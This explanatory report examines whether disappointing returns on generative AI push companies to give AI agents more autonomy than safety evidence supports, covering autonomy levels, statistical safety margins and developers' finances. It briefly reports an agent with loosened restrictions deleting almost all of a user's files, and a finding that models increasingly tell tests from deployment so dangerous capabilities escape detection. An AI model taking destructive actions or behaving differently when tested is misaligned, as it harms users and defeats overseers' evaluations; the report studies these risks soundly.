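# Commercial pressure and the autonomy given to AI agents

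## What is the claim, and what is a safety margin for an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. A chatbot can draft an email about a refund, while an agent can also look up the order, pay the refund and send the email. An agent's autonomy is how much it may do, and for how long, before a person must approve or check its work. Two kinds of company set this autonomy. A developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains AI models, sells access to them and chooses what its products permit by default. An adopter, such as a bank or a software firm, uses a developer's models or agents and chooses what to permit on its own systems.

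Some critics of the industry think companies give AI agents more freedom than anyone has shown to be safe because they have spent heavily on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and earned less from it than they hoped. Testing this claim first requires a way to tell how much freedom the evidence supports.

### Agents and the ladder of autonomy

Companies disagree on whether an AI system must operate with little supervision to count as an agent. OpenAI's early white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, defines agentic systems as ones that pursue complex goals "with limited direct supervision". Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that let it act, because its researchers needed something they could count in usage records. Anthropic's definition is more useful here because it leaves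 the level of supervision open, so a system that needs human approval before every step is still an agent, but one with little autonomy.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable model consult the user before each action, or let a weak one run alone on a narrow job. This matters for the claim because, if autonomy simply followed from capability, there would be no decision for commercial pressure to influence. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act on an intention, which depends heavily on the tools an agent has. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can only call a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, and is fairly harmless.

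Scales of autonomy are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment, and carmakers and regulators now use a similar one for driving automation. Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Four levels are enough for the question here.

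| Rung | What the agent may do | What the person does | Nearest role in Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting | Proposes an action | Decides, and carries it out | Operator |
| Acting after approval | Acts once a person agrees | Approves or rejects, either every action or only the consequential ones | Approver |
| Acting under monitoring | Acts at once | Watches, and can stop the agent | Observer |
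| Acting unchecked | Acts at once | Finds out afterwards, if at all | None |

(The collaborator and consultant roles mostly concern how a person and an agent share the planning, so they have no row of their own.)

One product can operate at several levels of autonomy. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can switch on automatic approval. The agent is then monitored only while the user watches it. If the user walks away, it runs unchecked under the same settings. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of autonomy scales, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

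### The safety margin

Engineers make a beam stronger than its load requires. If a beam fails at 10 tonnes and is meant to carry at most 4, its factor of safety is 2.5, and the spare 6 tonnes allow for misuse, decay and whatever the designer failed to foresee. For an agent, the load is the autonomy that a company grants, and the strength is the most autonomy that the evidence supports at an accepted level of harm. The safety margin is the strength minus the load, so it is negative when a company grants more autonomy than the evidence supports.

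The analogy is imperfect. Steel has a known strength, whereas an agent's safety has to be inferred from trials, so a margin can be thin either because the agent is dangerous or because nobody has tested it enough. Someone also has to choose the accepted level of harm, so a firm can widen its margin on paper by quietly accepting more harm, without making the agent any safer.

A safeguard is anything that widens the safety margin. Human approval and monitoring catch bad actions. Limited permissions and isolation (running the agent on a machine cut off from everything else) restrict what a bad action can reach, and undoing an action can repair the damage. Testing before release finds problems while they are easier to fix. From a sample of nearly a million actions by its customers' software, Anthropic estimated in February 2026 that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, that 73% had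 a person involved in some way, and that 0.8% were irreversible. Anthropic's own model classified the actions, and it could not detect safeguards that customers had built elsewhere.

An incident in July 2026 shows what thin safeguards look like in practice. The investor Matt Shumer left an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on his Mac with fewer safety restrictions than normal. Shumer said it deleted almost all his files (Fortune, 2026). The agent had worked alone for more than an hour before he stepped in. Permissions were loose, nobody was approving actions, and the monitoring came too late.

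Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks a day and takes a harmful action in 1 of every 2,000. Without review, that is 0.5 harms a day, or one every two days. If a reviewer catches 80% of the harmful actions, 0.1 a day get through, or one every ten days. If the firm accepts up to 0.2 harms a day, the agent with review has a safety margin of a factor of 2, while the same model without review exceeds the limit by a factor of 2.5.

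The firm can also use up this margin without dismissing the reviewer. If the agent's workload grows to 5,000 tasks a day and the reviewer somehow keeps pace, harm is back at 0.5 a day. More likely the reviewer does not keep pace. If the share caught drops to 40%, even the original 1,000 tasks produce 0.3 harms a day, and the firm is over its limit with every formal safeguard still in place. Feng and colleagues worry about exactly this kind of rubber-stamping, and point out that an agent which needs only a simple click to proceed may be about as risky as one that needs nothing. An approval step is worth what it catches. (The count also treats a lost draft and a leaked customer database as one harm each. A real firm would need a separate limit for each kind.)

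### How much a clean record supports

In the example, the rate of harm was known. In practice, a company has only a record of trials, often a clean one, and has to decide how much autonomy that record supports.

The statistical "rule of three" estimates how high an agent's failure rate could still be after a run of trials with no failures. If the agent fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others, the chance of N clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^N. Setting this chance to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/N for small p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. N trials with no failure therefore support, at 95% confidence, only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3/N. After 3,000 clean trials, the lowest limit a company can claim at that confidence is about 1 in 1,000.

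The rule comes from medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero for new keyhole operations. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. Researchers now also apply it to machines. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey covering robots, gives the exact bounds for small samples: 20 clean trials rule out only failure rates above 13.9%, and 50 rule out those above 5.8%. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), which tests agents that operate computer networks, estimates that it takes a few hundred clean runs in each test condition to show that damage occurs less than 1% of the time.

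For the agent with the reviewer, the rule calls for a long test. An agent that does harm once in 2,000 tasks has about a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without harm, so a clean test of that length could easily miss the problem. If the firm wants to drop the reviewer and keep harm at 0.1 a day, the agent's own rate must be below 1 in 10,000. Supporting that takes 30,000 clean trials, which is a month of the agent's entire output. The agent must also be much safer than this limit to be likely to pass. At a true rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 it would pass only 5% of the time, and even at 1 in 100,000 it would fail about a quarter of the time.

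Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, point out that the rule of three gives a worst case, and that the most likely risk is much closer to zero. For a record of N trials with no failures, they propose 2/(5N) as a best estimate. Under that formula, an agent would need 4,000 trials without a failure to reach an estimated risk of 1 in 10,000, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three. Two honest firms with the same data could therefore release weeks or even months apart, and each could maintain that it had followed the evidence. Anyone who accuses firms of running "ahead of the evidence" has to specify which standard they broke. The worst case seems the right standard for actions that nobody can undo, though the best estimate will often be enough for edits to a document with a version history.

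In other respects the rule is too lenient, because its assumptions rarely hold for agents. It requires trials that are independent and resemble real use. *Physical AI* warns that trials sharing a setup or an operator may fail or succeed together. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Once an agent has a new tool or works in a new environment, its earlier trials also no longer represent its current use. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates capping an agent's autonomy, which a developer would have to renew after any such change.

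*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited what developers publish and points out that a reported failure rate of 0% supports no bound without the number of trials, N. When developers do give numbers, these may count repeated attempts at one task, or tasks with up to 30 attempts each, and neither count can be used as N.

Companies find a failure, fix it and start testing again, which gives an agent more chances to pass by luck. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 passes a 3,000-trial test about 5% of the time. If the fixes achieve nothing and the developer runs the test up to ten times, the chance of at least one pass rises to 40%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for developers who check their results as they go.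 It estimates the chance that the next run will bring a kind of failure not seen before. The method works like a gambler betting that this chance is no longer above some level. Each run without a new kind of failure adds a little to the gambler's stake, each new kind cuts it, and a large enough stake is grounds for concluding that the gambler is right. The resulting bound is valid whenever the developer chooses to stop. On records of real coding sessions, it was tighter than the standard alternatives.

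Li and colleagues describe the decision to stop testing as a trade-off between the time and resources that more testing takes and the failures that less testing would leave undiscovered. Neither their method nor the rule of three determines how much risk to accept. The company decides that, and this is the decision that disappointing returns could affect.

### The claim and its rivals

The claim has four links:

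1. Returns on generative AI disappoint the firms that have paid for it.
2. More autonomy promises better returns.
3. Firms therefore extend autonomy.
4. They do so ahead of the evidence of safety.

*Scientific American*'s *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* states the core of the claim: "Facing pressure to show returns on multibillion-dollar investments, AI developers are promoting agents". The article was written when OpenAI's first agent, Operator, was still a plan. It also reports that some experts fear the industry puts speed over safety, and quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on a "real conflict of interest" between making money and protecting the public. This evidence is thin. The article gives no case of a firm that widened an agent's permissions because revenue was short, and it mentions that developers were wary of trusting agents in high-stakes work.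 In *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers*, Joshi (2025) separately states the last step of the claim, that companies deploy agents faster than developers can answer critical questions about them.

One part of the claim can be false even if the others are true. A firm might extend an agent's autonomy purely for money but stay within what its tests support, in which case the profit motive did no harm. A firm might also earn a lot while giving its agents far more autonomy than the evidence supports, but for reasons other than money. The danger would then be real, but commercial pressure wouldn't be the cause. The causal link is the hardest part to establish, because at least four other things could produce the same behaviour.

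Rivalry is the hardest explanation to separate from weak returns, since a firm that is losing money usually has competitors too. The best comparison would be between a profitable firm with a close rival and an unprofitable firm without one. If the profitable firm loosens its controls faster, rivalry is the main cause. Timing also helps, because changes driven by rivalry should follow a competitor's launch, while changes driven by weak returns should follow a missed revenue target. If a competitor pauses, a firm can slow down too if it was only racing, but not if it is short of revenue.

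If better models were the only reason for growing autonomy, autonomy would jump with each release, and the rate of harm per task would fall enough to keep the safety margin the same. Anthropic has data on the first prediction. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, with no jumps at new releases. This is evidence against capability as the only cause, but it gives little support to the claim about commercial pressure, because users decided how long to let the agent run, and Anthropic suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed.

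Anthropic concludes nearly the opposite of the claim: users give models less latitude than the models can handle. It relies partly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a human nearly five hours. But that success rate doesn't show whether an agent does harm once in 2,000 tasks or once in 20,000. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it sells the product. Its finding shows that models have unused capability, not that they have a wide safety margin.

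Customer demand and investor pressure are often cited together. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, explains that AI companies build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them, without elaborating. One way to distinguish the two is to see whether customers or developers act first. When customers turn on an option that is off by default, such as automatic approval in Claude Code, demand is enough to explain the change. Demand explains much less when a developer changes the default to allow more autonomy, or keeps promoting unsupervised use after customers have become cautious.

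Some adopters seem to have become more cautious. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two VentureBeat surveys of companies that use agents. In July, 75% allowed agents to make certain changes to live systems without human review, or were preparing to allow it within a year. In August, the share was 56%. The 19-point drop may partly reflect differences in who answered. Still, if these companies' returns did not improve over the summer, a retreat is the opposite of what the claim predicts for them.

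The last rival explanation, approval fatigue, involves no decision by management. People who must approve hundreds of harmless actions stop reading them. If this is the cause, people will spend less time on each approval and catch a smaller share of bad actions while official permissions stay the same. It will also happen to hobbyists and charities as readily as to firms with investors to satisfy. Anthropic's figures fit this only partly. New users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so at least some of them had moved from approving to monitoring. The figures don't show whether monitoring catches as many harmful actions as approval did.

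## Are the returns on generative AI weak?

The claim begins with disappointing returns on generative AI, in which three groups of companies have money at stake. Adopters pay for AI and hope to recover the money through lower costs or higher sales. Developers pay for computing capacity and hope to recover the money from adopters. Data centre builders pay for buildings and chips and hope to recover the money from developers. One group can do badly while another does well, at least for a while, because a developer still earns revenue from a subscription that an adopter wastes.

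"Weak" is also ambiguous. An investment may lose money, or it may make a profit but less than planned. A smaller profit than planned can still badly hurt a firm that has already signed contracts on the assumption that the plan would work.

### What adopters report

In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the consultancy McKinsey asked 1,719 people in 97 countries directly about AI's effect on profit. It ran the survey in May and June and weighted the answers by each country's share of the world economy. About 37% said AI had added to their organisation's operating profit, roughly the same share as in 2025, although more of the organisations had moved from trials to using AI at scale (44%, up from 38%). Only 6% both credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its effect significant.

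These are the respondents' opinions, because nobody can run the same company without AI to compare the results. Many respondents were senior executives, who may have approved the spending they were judging. McKinsey also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that firms do best when they redesign their work around AI, because it advises firms on how to do that.

A survey by economists at several central banks and universities had bleaker results. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia how AI had affected their firms over the previous three years, and nine in ten reported no effect on productivity or employment. The paper came out in February 2026, so those three years include a long stretch when models were much weaker than they are now.

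Individual workers are far more enthusiastic. In McKinsey's survey, 80% said AI had made them more productive. The two results can be reconciled by looking at how little executives use AI. Yotzov and colleagues found that they averaged 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Even doubling what someone got done in those hours would raise their total output by less than 4%, and profits would rise only if the time saved went into something profitable. An executive would struggle to spot an effect of that size in the accounts.

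Some departments do report savings. Among McKinsey's respondents whose organisations use AI in supply chain management, about four in ten said it had cut costs there, mostly by 10% or less. About a third of those using it in software engineering reported lower costs. *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) cites an October 2025 survey by the Wharton business school in which 75% of companies reported a positive return on generative AI. Both this figure and McKinsey's 37% could be right, because a project can earn back more than it cost without visibly changing the whole company's profits.

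The clearest sign of disappointment is that fewer firms have cut staff because of AI than expected to. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. Cutting staff is only one way to profit from AI, but many of these firms were counting on it. Even so, the share expecting cuts in the coming year rose to 39%. The executives in *Firm Data on AI* had more modest expectations, predicting that AI would raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over three years.

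The number of firms using AI doesn't settle the question of returns, though people often cite it as if it did. In September 2025 a chart by the investment firm Apollo, based on US Census Bureau data, appeared to show large companies losing interest in AI. Willison (2026) updated the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI. Part of that rise is an artefact of the survey, because in November 2025 the Bureau broadened its question from AI use in producing goods and services to use in any business function. But use kept growing under the new wording, from 17.3% of all US businesses that month to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

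Other counts of AI use are much higher, though they don't measure returns either. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, and nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents reported regular use. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that the sources count different things. The first figure comes from Ramp, a payments company, which looks for AI purchases among the businesses in its own records, while McKinsey asks individuals about their employers.

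The Census Bureau asked firms whether AI had changed their total employment. In the survey that ended in February 2026, 95.7% reported no change, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*).

### The 95% figure

The claim that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots are failing deserves much less weight than it gets. News outlets around the world reported it in August 2025 as the finding of an MIT study. The story contributed to a fall in technology shares, and people who think AI is overhyped still often cite the number.

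The report came from Project NANDA, a group at MIT that works on AI agents. Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, went through its numbers. Of the organisations in the study, 60% had looked into custom AI tools for a particular task, 20% had tried one in a pilot, and 5% had put one into successful use. The 95% therefore includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. About a quarter of the organisations that ran one succeeded.

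The report also set a high bar for success, requiring a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months. A tool that broke even, or paid off in its second year, counted as a failure. The Wharton professor Kevin Werbach, quoted in Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025), points out that "unsuccessful" in the report explicitly doesn't mean "zero returns". And the figure leaves out ordinary chatbots, which staff at over 90% of the companies regularly used for work.

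The sample is also small. Wiblin thinks the 5% rests on the study's 52 interviews, which would make it two or three companies. If three of the 52 succeeded, and the 52 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 16% (a 95% confidence interval). Wiblin's own corrected figure of a quarter is even less certain, because a fifth of 52 is only about ten companies, and three successes in ten are compatible with any true rate between 7% and 65%. So the study can't show whether pilots usually fail or do fairly well. It does support the claim that few of these companies had a custom tool in use with a large, quick payoff by mid-2025, when many of the projects ran on models from 2024.

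The report is more interesting as a sales argument. It blames poor results on tools that don't learn or remember, and it recommends agents as the remedy, naming NANDA among the best ways forward. All four authors were working on agents. In this case, at least, people did use a story about weak returns to promote agents, which fits the claim. The report offers no evidence on whether any company loosened its controls as a result.

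### Cancelled projects and rising budgets

The research firm Gartner (2025) predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027, because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. That deadline is still a year away. Gartner published the forecast with a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees. It asked them how much their organisations had invested in agents (19% said significantly, 42% conservatively), but didn't ask about cancellations.

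Even if the forecast comes true, it won't show that agents lose money. A firm that starts ten projects at $1 million each, cancels four of them halfway and earns $2 million from each of the other six has spent $8 million and taken in $12 million. A firm that cancels a project because its value is unclear has had a weak return, but Gartner also expects cancellations because of inadequate risk controls, and those would show the restraint that firms are claimed to lack.

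The same announcement contains a version of the claim's next step. Gartner's analyst Anushree Verma said most agent projects lacked much value because the models of the time weren't mature enough to pursue complex business goals autonomously. On that view, returns are weak because agents can't yet do enough alone, and a manager who shares it has a reason to give them more freedom as soon as they seem able to use it. (Verma's own advice was to use agents only where the value was clear.)

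One in five of McKinsey's respondents said running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. According to Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, some organisations have already cut back because of usage costs. Yet 60% of McKinsey's respondents expected their organisations to invest more in the coming year, which suggests that most adopters still expect returns.

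Returns on generative AI have been weak for adopters, but only in a limited sense. Most adopters can't yet identify a profit from AI, and savings on staff have come more slowly than they expected. The evidence doesn't show that most are losing money on it or that most of their projects fail.

The claim also requires that disappointed adopters be the ones handing work to agents, and McKinsey's figures fit this poorly. Among the 6% with the best returns, 40% were using agents at scale (excluding coding agents), compared with 15% of everyone else. The successful firms were also more likely to have decided when a person must check an AI's output, and to be working on the risk of unauthorised actions. Agents may have caused the good returns, or well-run firms may simply be better at both. The successful group had only 92 respondents, so the exact percentages are rough, and using agents at scale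 isn't the same as leaving them unsupervised. Still, if poor returns were simply pushing firms into agents, we would expect the less successful firms to use them more.

### Developers: fast growth and large promises

Anthropic's sales are strong. Its revenue rose from $787 million in the second quarter of 2025 (Fortune, 2026) to $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than 21 times as much. The later figure is from an amendment, dated November 2, to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, also highlights a "net revenue retention" of about 900%, which means that customers who were already paying a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Few customers would spend on this scale if they thought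 the technology was useless, though they can overspend on a promising one.

Profit is more complicated, because three measures of the same quarter give very different answers.

| Measure | Third quarter of 2026 | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted operating profit | About $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue | Leaves out pay in shares and charges for matching employees' donations |
| Operating result | Loss of $567 million | Counts those costs |
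| Net result | Loss of $23.3 billion | Also counts a rise in the value of convertible notes |

Most of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss came from an increase in the value of its convertible notes, as Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Convertible notes are loans that the lender can swap for shares, so they become more valuable when the shares do. Accounting rules treat that increase as a loss for the company. This part of the loss grew because investors valued Anthropic more highly, so it is a sign of their confidence rather than of a failing business.

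The operating loss reflects real but mostly unusual costs. Anthropic attributes it primarily to $2.0 billion of donation matching, which involved no cash, and $5.0 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls it profitable outright and notes that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year.

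Any financial pressure on Anthropic comes from what it has promised to pay. The company has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, which Rijo describes as stretching over two decades. Nearly all of that is for computing capacity and related infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments.

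Anthropic has about $70 billion in commitments due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Four quarters like the last one would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than it owes, even before it pays its staff. Anthropic therefore needs to keep growing, but it isn't about to run out of money. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover the coming year's commitments twice.

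A thriving company can get into trouble this way. Suppose a developer has revenue of $100 million this year and expects to double it. It signs contracts for $120 million of computing next year, and its other costs will be $50 million. If revenue doubles, it makes $30 million. If revenue grows by 50%, which would be fast for almost any other business, it takes in $150 million, owes $170 million and loses $20 million. If it had rented computing as needed, it could have bought less. But renting at short notice is expensive, as Anthropic's third quarter shows, and the company is signing long contracts partly to lower its costs, even though they commit it to a fixed bill.

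Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year, but investors had already paid for a lot of growth. In May they valued the company at $965 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), about 14 times its current annual rate of revenue. Forrester expects that once the shares are on the market, Anthropic will have to choose between pursuing its research plans, perhaps at a loss, and delivering results to its shareholders.

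Some of the slowdown comes from rivals. Contractual discounts and lower prices on new models reduced revenue growth by about $600 million between the two quarters, and Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may be the cause. Mowshowitz thinks customers disliked several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI had an impressive one, and expects growth to pick up again. Rivalry is even harder to separate from financial pressure when a rival's launch can slow a developer's revenue growth within weeks.

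Weak returns for adopters could hurt developers too, if customers decide that AI costs more than it brings in. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) warned in June that Anthropic had the most to lose from a backlash because it depends heavily on business customers. Anthropic's revenue then grew by 47% in the following quarter, so any backlash in that period was small.

OpenAI may be the better case for the claim. It raised $122 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. In June, Fortune (2026) mentioned a report that the company had missed some of its internal targets for revenue and users. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, replied that it was meeting its objectives and saw a "vertical wall of demand". Both may be true, since a company can have enormous demand and still have planned for more. If missed targets lead developers to loosen their agents' controls,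 OpenAI's decisions in the months after the reported shortfall are a good place to look for evidence of it.

So the premise that returns are weak is wrong for developers if it means that AI isn't selling, but it holds as a claim about expectations. Anthropic, at least, has made commitments that it can comfortably pay for only if it keeps growing fast, and both companies have investors who paid for that growth. This pressure exists even in good years, because each success justifies a larger commitment.

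### The companies that build data centres

Builders of computing capacity expect income from the spending that AI developers have committed to. Anthropic has promised to spend about $121.3 billion with Google's cloud business alone, up from $114.5 billion in the previous week's filing. For now, builders with spare capacity can also sell it at high prices, so weak sales are not their problem either. Anthropic, for example, spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in one quarter.

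The risk to data-centre builders is further off. A builder pays for the buildings and chips first and collects over many years, from a few customers who can pay in full only if their own revenue keeps growing. If adopters lose patience, the effects will reach developers first, then builders when developers try to renegotiate. Nobody can yet say whether the return on these data centres is good or bad, because most of the money has yet to be paid.

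A company that only rents out computing capacity doesn't decide what an agent may do without approval, so commercial pressure on it can affect agents only through the developers who owe it money. Google is an exception because it rents capacity to Anthropic and also develops its own models and agents. Its managers are responsible for both the cost of the data centres and how much freedom its agents get.

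## Why does an unsupervised agent earn more than a supervised one?

Anthropic has about $895 billion in spending commitments, so it needs customers who will use a lot of computing. An agent that works for hours without stopping uses far more than a person typing questions into a chatbot. Whether the seller makes money from that extra use depends on what it charges for.

### From users to finished work

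Software companies have long charged businesses a monthly fee for each user. Under this pricing, the seller does best with many users who each do little, and an agent that works all night adds to the seller's computing costs but not its revenue. Businesses also pay for each person who supervises an agent, so the seller has no reason to want fewer supervisors. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, grew by only 10% in 2023 as its customers' support teams shrank and needed fewer licences, according to Sacra's *Outcome-Based Pricing Shrinks Support Teams*.

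GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, shows how agents disrupt this arrangement. Until June 2026, subscribers paid a flat $10 to $39 a month for a set number of requests, and GitHub (2026) acknowledged that a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same. GitHub absorbed much of the cost. On June 1 it switched to metered billing. Plan prices stayed the same, but the fee now buys credits of equal value, which customers use up according to how many tokens (short chunks of text) the model reads and writes. GitHub promised to loosen its usage limits once the new billing was in place. Metering gave it a reason to allow the long autonomous sessions that it had reason to restrict under the flat fee.

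Under metered pricing, customers pay for the computing whether or not the work succeeds. EY's *How the agentic era is reshaping tech* (2026) describes "token anxiety" among companies whose once-fixed software budgets have become unpredictable. Some respond with spending ceilings, limits on how often an agent can call a model, and kill switches. They want to save money, but a spending ceiling also stops an agent that has gone wrong and keeps running.

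Outcome pricing, or charging for each completed piece of work, moves the cost of failure to the seller. Intercom charges $0.99 for each outcome from its customer-service agent, Fin. According to Pulse's unsigned guide *What is outcome-based pricing and why are AI vendors adopting it* (2026), in April 2026 HubSpot charged $0.50 for each conversation its agent resolved, Zendesk about $1.50 and Sierra $2 to $5.

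| What the customer pays for | Example | What raises the seller's profit | What a failed run does for the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user | Copilot before June 2026, roughly | More users, each using less computing | Costs it computing |
| Computing | Copilot since June 2026 | More computing | Earns as much as a successful run of the same length |
| Each outcome | Fin | More outcomes, with less computing for each | Costs it computing and earns no fee |

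Sacra points out that charging for each conversation Fin resolves also lets Intercom earn some of the money companies spend on wages and outsourced call centres, which is far more than they spend on support software. But a customer can pay for Fin out of its wage bill only if Fin takes over some of the work people were paid to do, and the customer still has to pay anyone who checks everything Fin does.

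### How much agents bring in

Coding agents earn by far the most. According to Rojas's *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (2026), businesses spent $34 billion on AI coding in 2026, and two companies took 70% of it. Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Code, which became generally available in May 2025, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026. Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) put the rate at over $6 billion by the end of March, $10 billion by the end of April and $14 billion in June. Claude Code's growth then slowed sharply, to 5.2% over the four weeks to August 10, while its rival, OpenAI's Codex, grew by 20.8%.

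Customer-service agents are a much smaller business. Fin's annual recurring revenue had risen from $1 million to over $100 million by February 2026, and it was resolving a million customer issues a week, according to GTMnow (2026). At $0.99 per issue, that comes to about $51 million a year, so the revenue figure probably includes other charges. Pulse puts Sierra's revenue at over $150 million a year. Salesforce, which sells agents to many of the same customers, now reports that its AI did 7.2 billion tasks in its latest quarter, compared with 4 billion in an earlier period, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). That count also includes AI features that aren't agents.

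Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, suggest that the first widely used AI products succeeded where people could check the output in seconds, as with chat, images and short pieces of code. If so, supervision didn't hold back the industry's early revenue, because it took so little time. Supervision becomes an obstacle when agents take on longer jobs.

### Why long runs use more computing

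An agent works in steps, and at each step the model typically rereads the record of everything so far. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record. The model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and so on, which makes 55,000 over 10 steps. Over n steps the total is 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2, so the model reads 5.05 million tokens in a run of 100 steps, but only 550,000 in ten separate runs of 10 steps. The long run uses about nine times as much computing for the same number of steps.

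In practice the gap is smaller, because developers charge less for text that the model has recently read, and agents can summarise old material. But under metering, the customer also pays for the extra work that long runs add. EY notes that agents start other agents to help them, run checks and retry failed actions.

Anthropic has room to earn more from business users who don't write code. They spend less than $75 a month on Claude on average, according to the company's IPO filing, as reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent that reads files and operates applications to do office work, and in September it began merging Cowork with its ordinary chatbot. A user can now go from asking a question to handing over a long task in the same conversation. Customers may well want this, but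 Anthropic also has a financial reason to offer it.

Falling prices add to the commercial advantage of unsupervised agents. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A developer that earns 40% less from each task needs customers to run about 67% more tasks to bring in the same revenue, which is hard if a person has to check every one.

### What a reviewer costs

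Suppose an employee who earns $30 an hour spends 20 minutes on a task, which costs $10 in wages. An agent can do it for $1 of computing. If someone then spends six minutes checking the result, the check costs $3 and cuts the employer's saving by a third, from $9 to $6.

Review also limits the volume of work. If each review takes six minutes, one reviewer can check 80 tasks in an eight-hour day. An agent that takes ten minutes per task can finish 144 in 24 hours. The firm must either leave 64 tasks waiting each day or hire a second reviewer for most of the day, and it faces the same choice for every agent it adds. If the reviewers need to be doctors or senior engineers, the firm may not be able to hire enough of them at any reasonable price.

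Catalini and colleagues build their theory around this bottleneck. The cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing improves, but the cost of checking it depends on human time, so agents can do more and more work that people can't afford to check. They call work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check the "Runaway Risk Zone", and argue that firms will find it "privately rational" to leave such work unchecked. Firms could use AI reviewers, but these may miss the same errors as the agents they check. The argument is theoretical, so it explains why a firm might drop its reviewers but doesn't estimate how many firms have.

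### When dropping review pays

Mistakes also have a cost, which can make review worthwhile. Suppose a firm sells a task for $10, computing costs $1 and review costs $3. The expected harm from mistakes is $5 a task without review and $1 with it. (Expected harm is an average, so $5 could mean a loss of $5,000 once in every 1,000 tasks.) Counting all the harm, a reviewed task is worth $10 − $1 − $3 − $1 = $5 and an unreviewed one is worth $10 − $1 − $5 = $4. Review is worthwhile here because it costs $3 and prevents $4 of harm.

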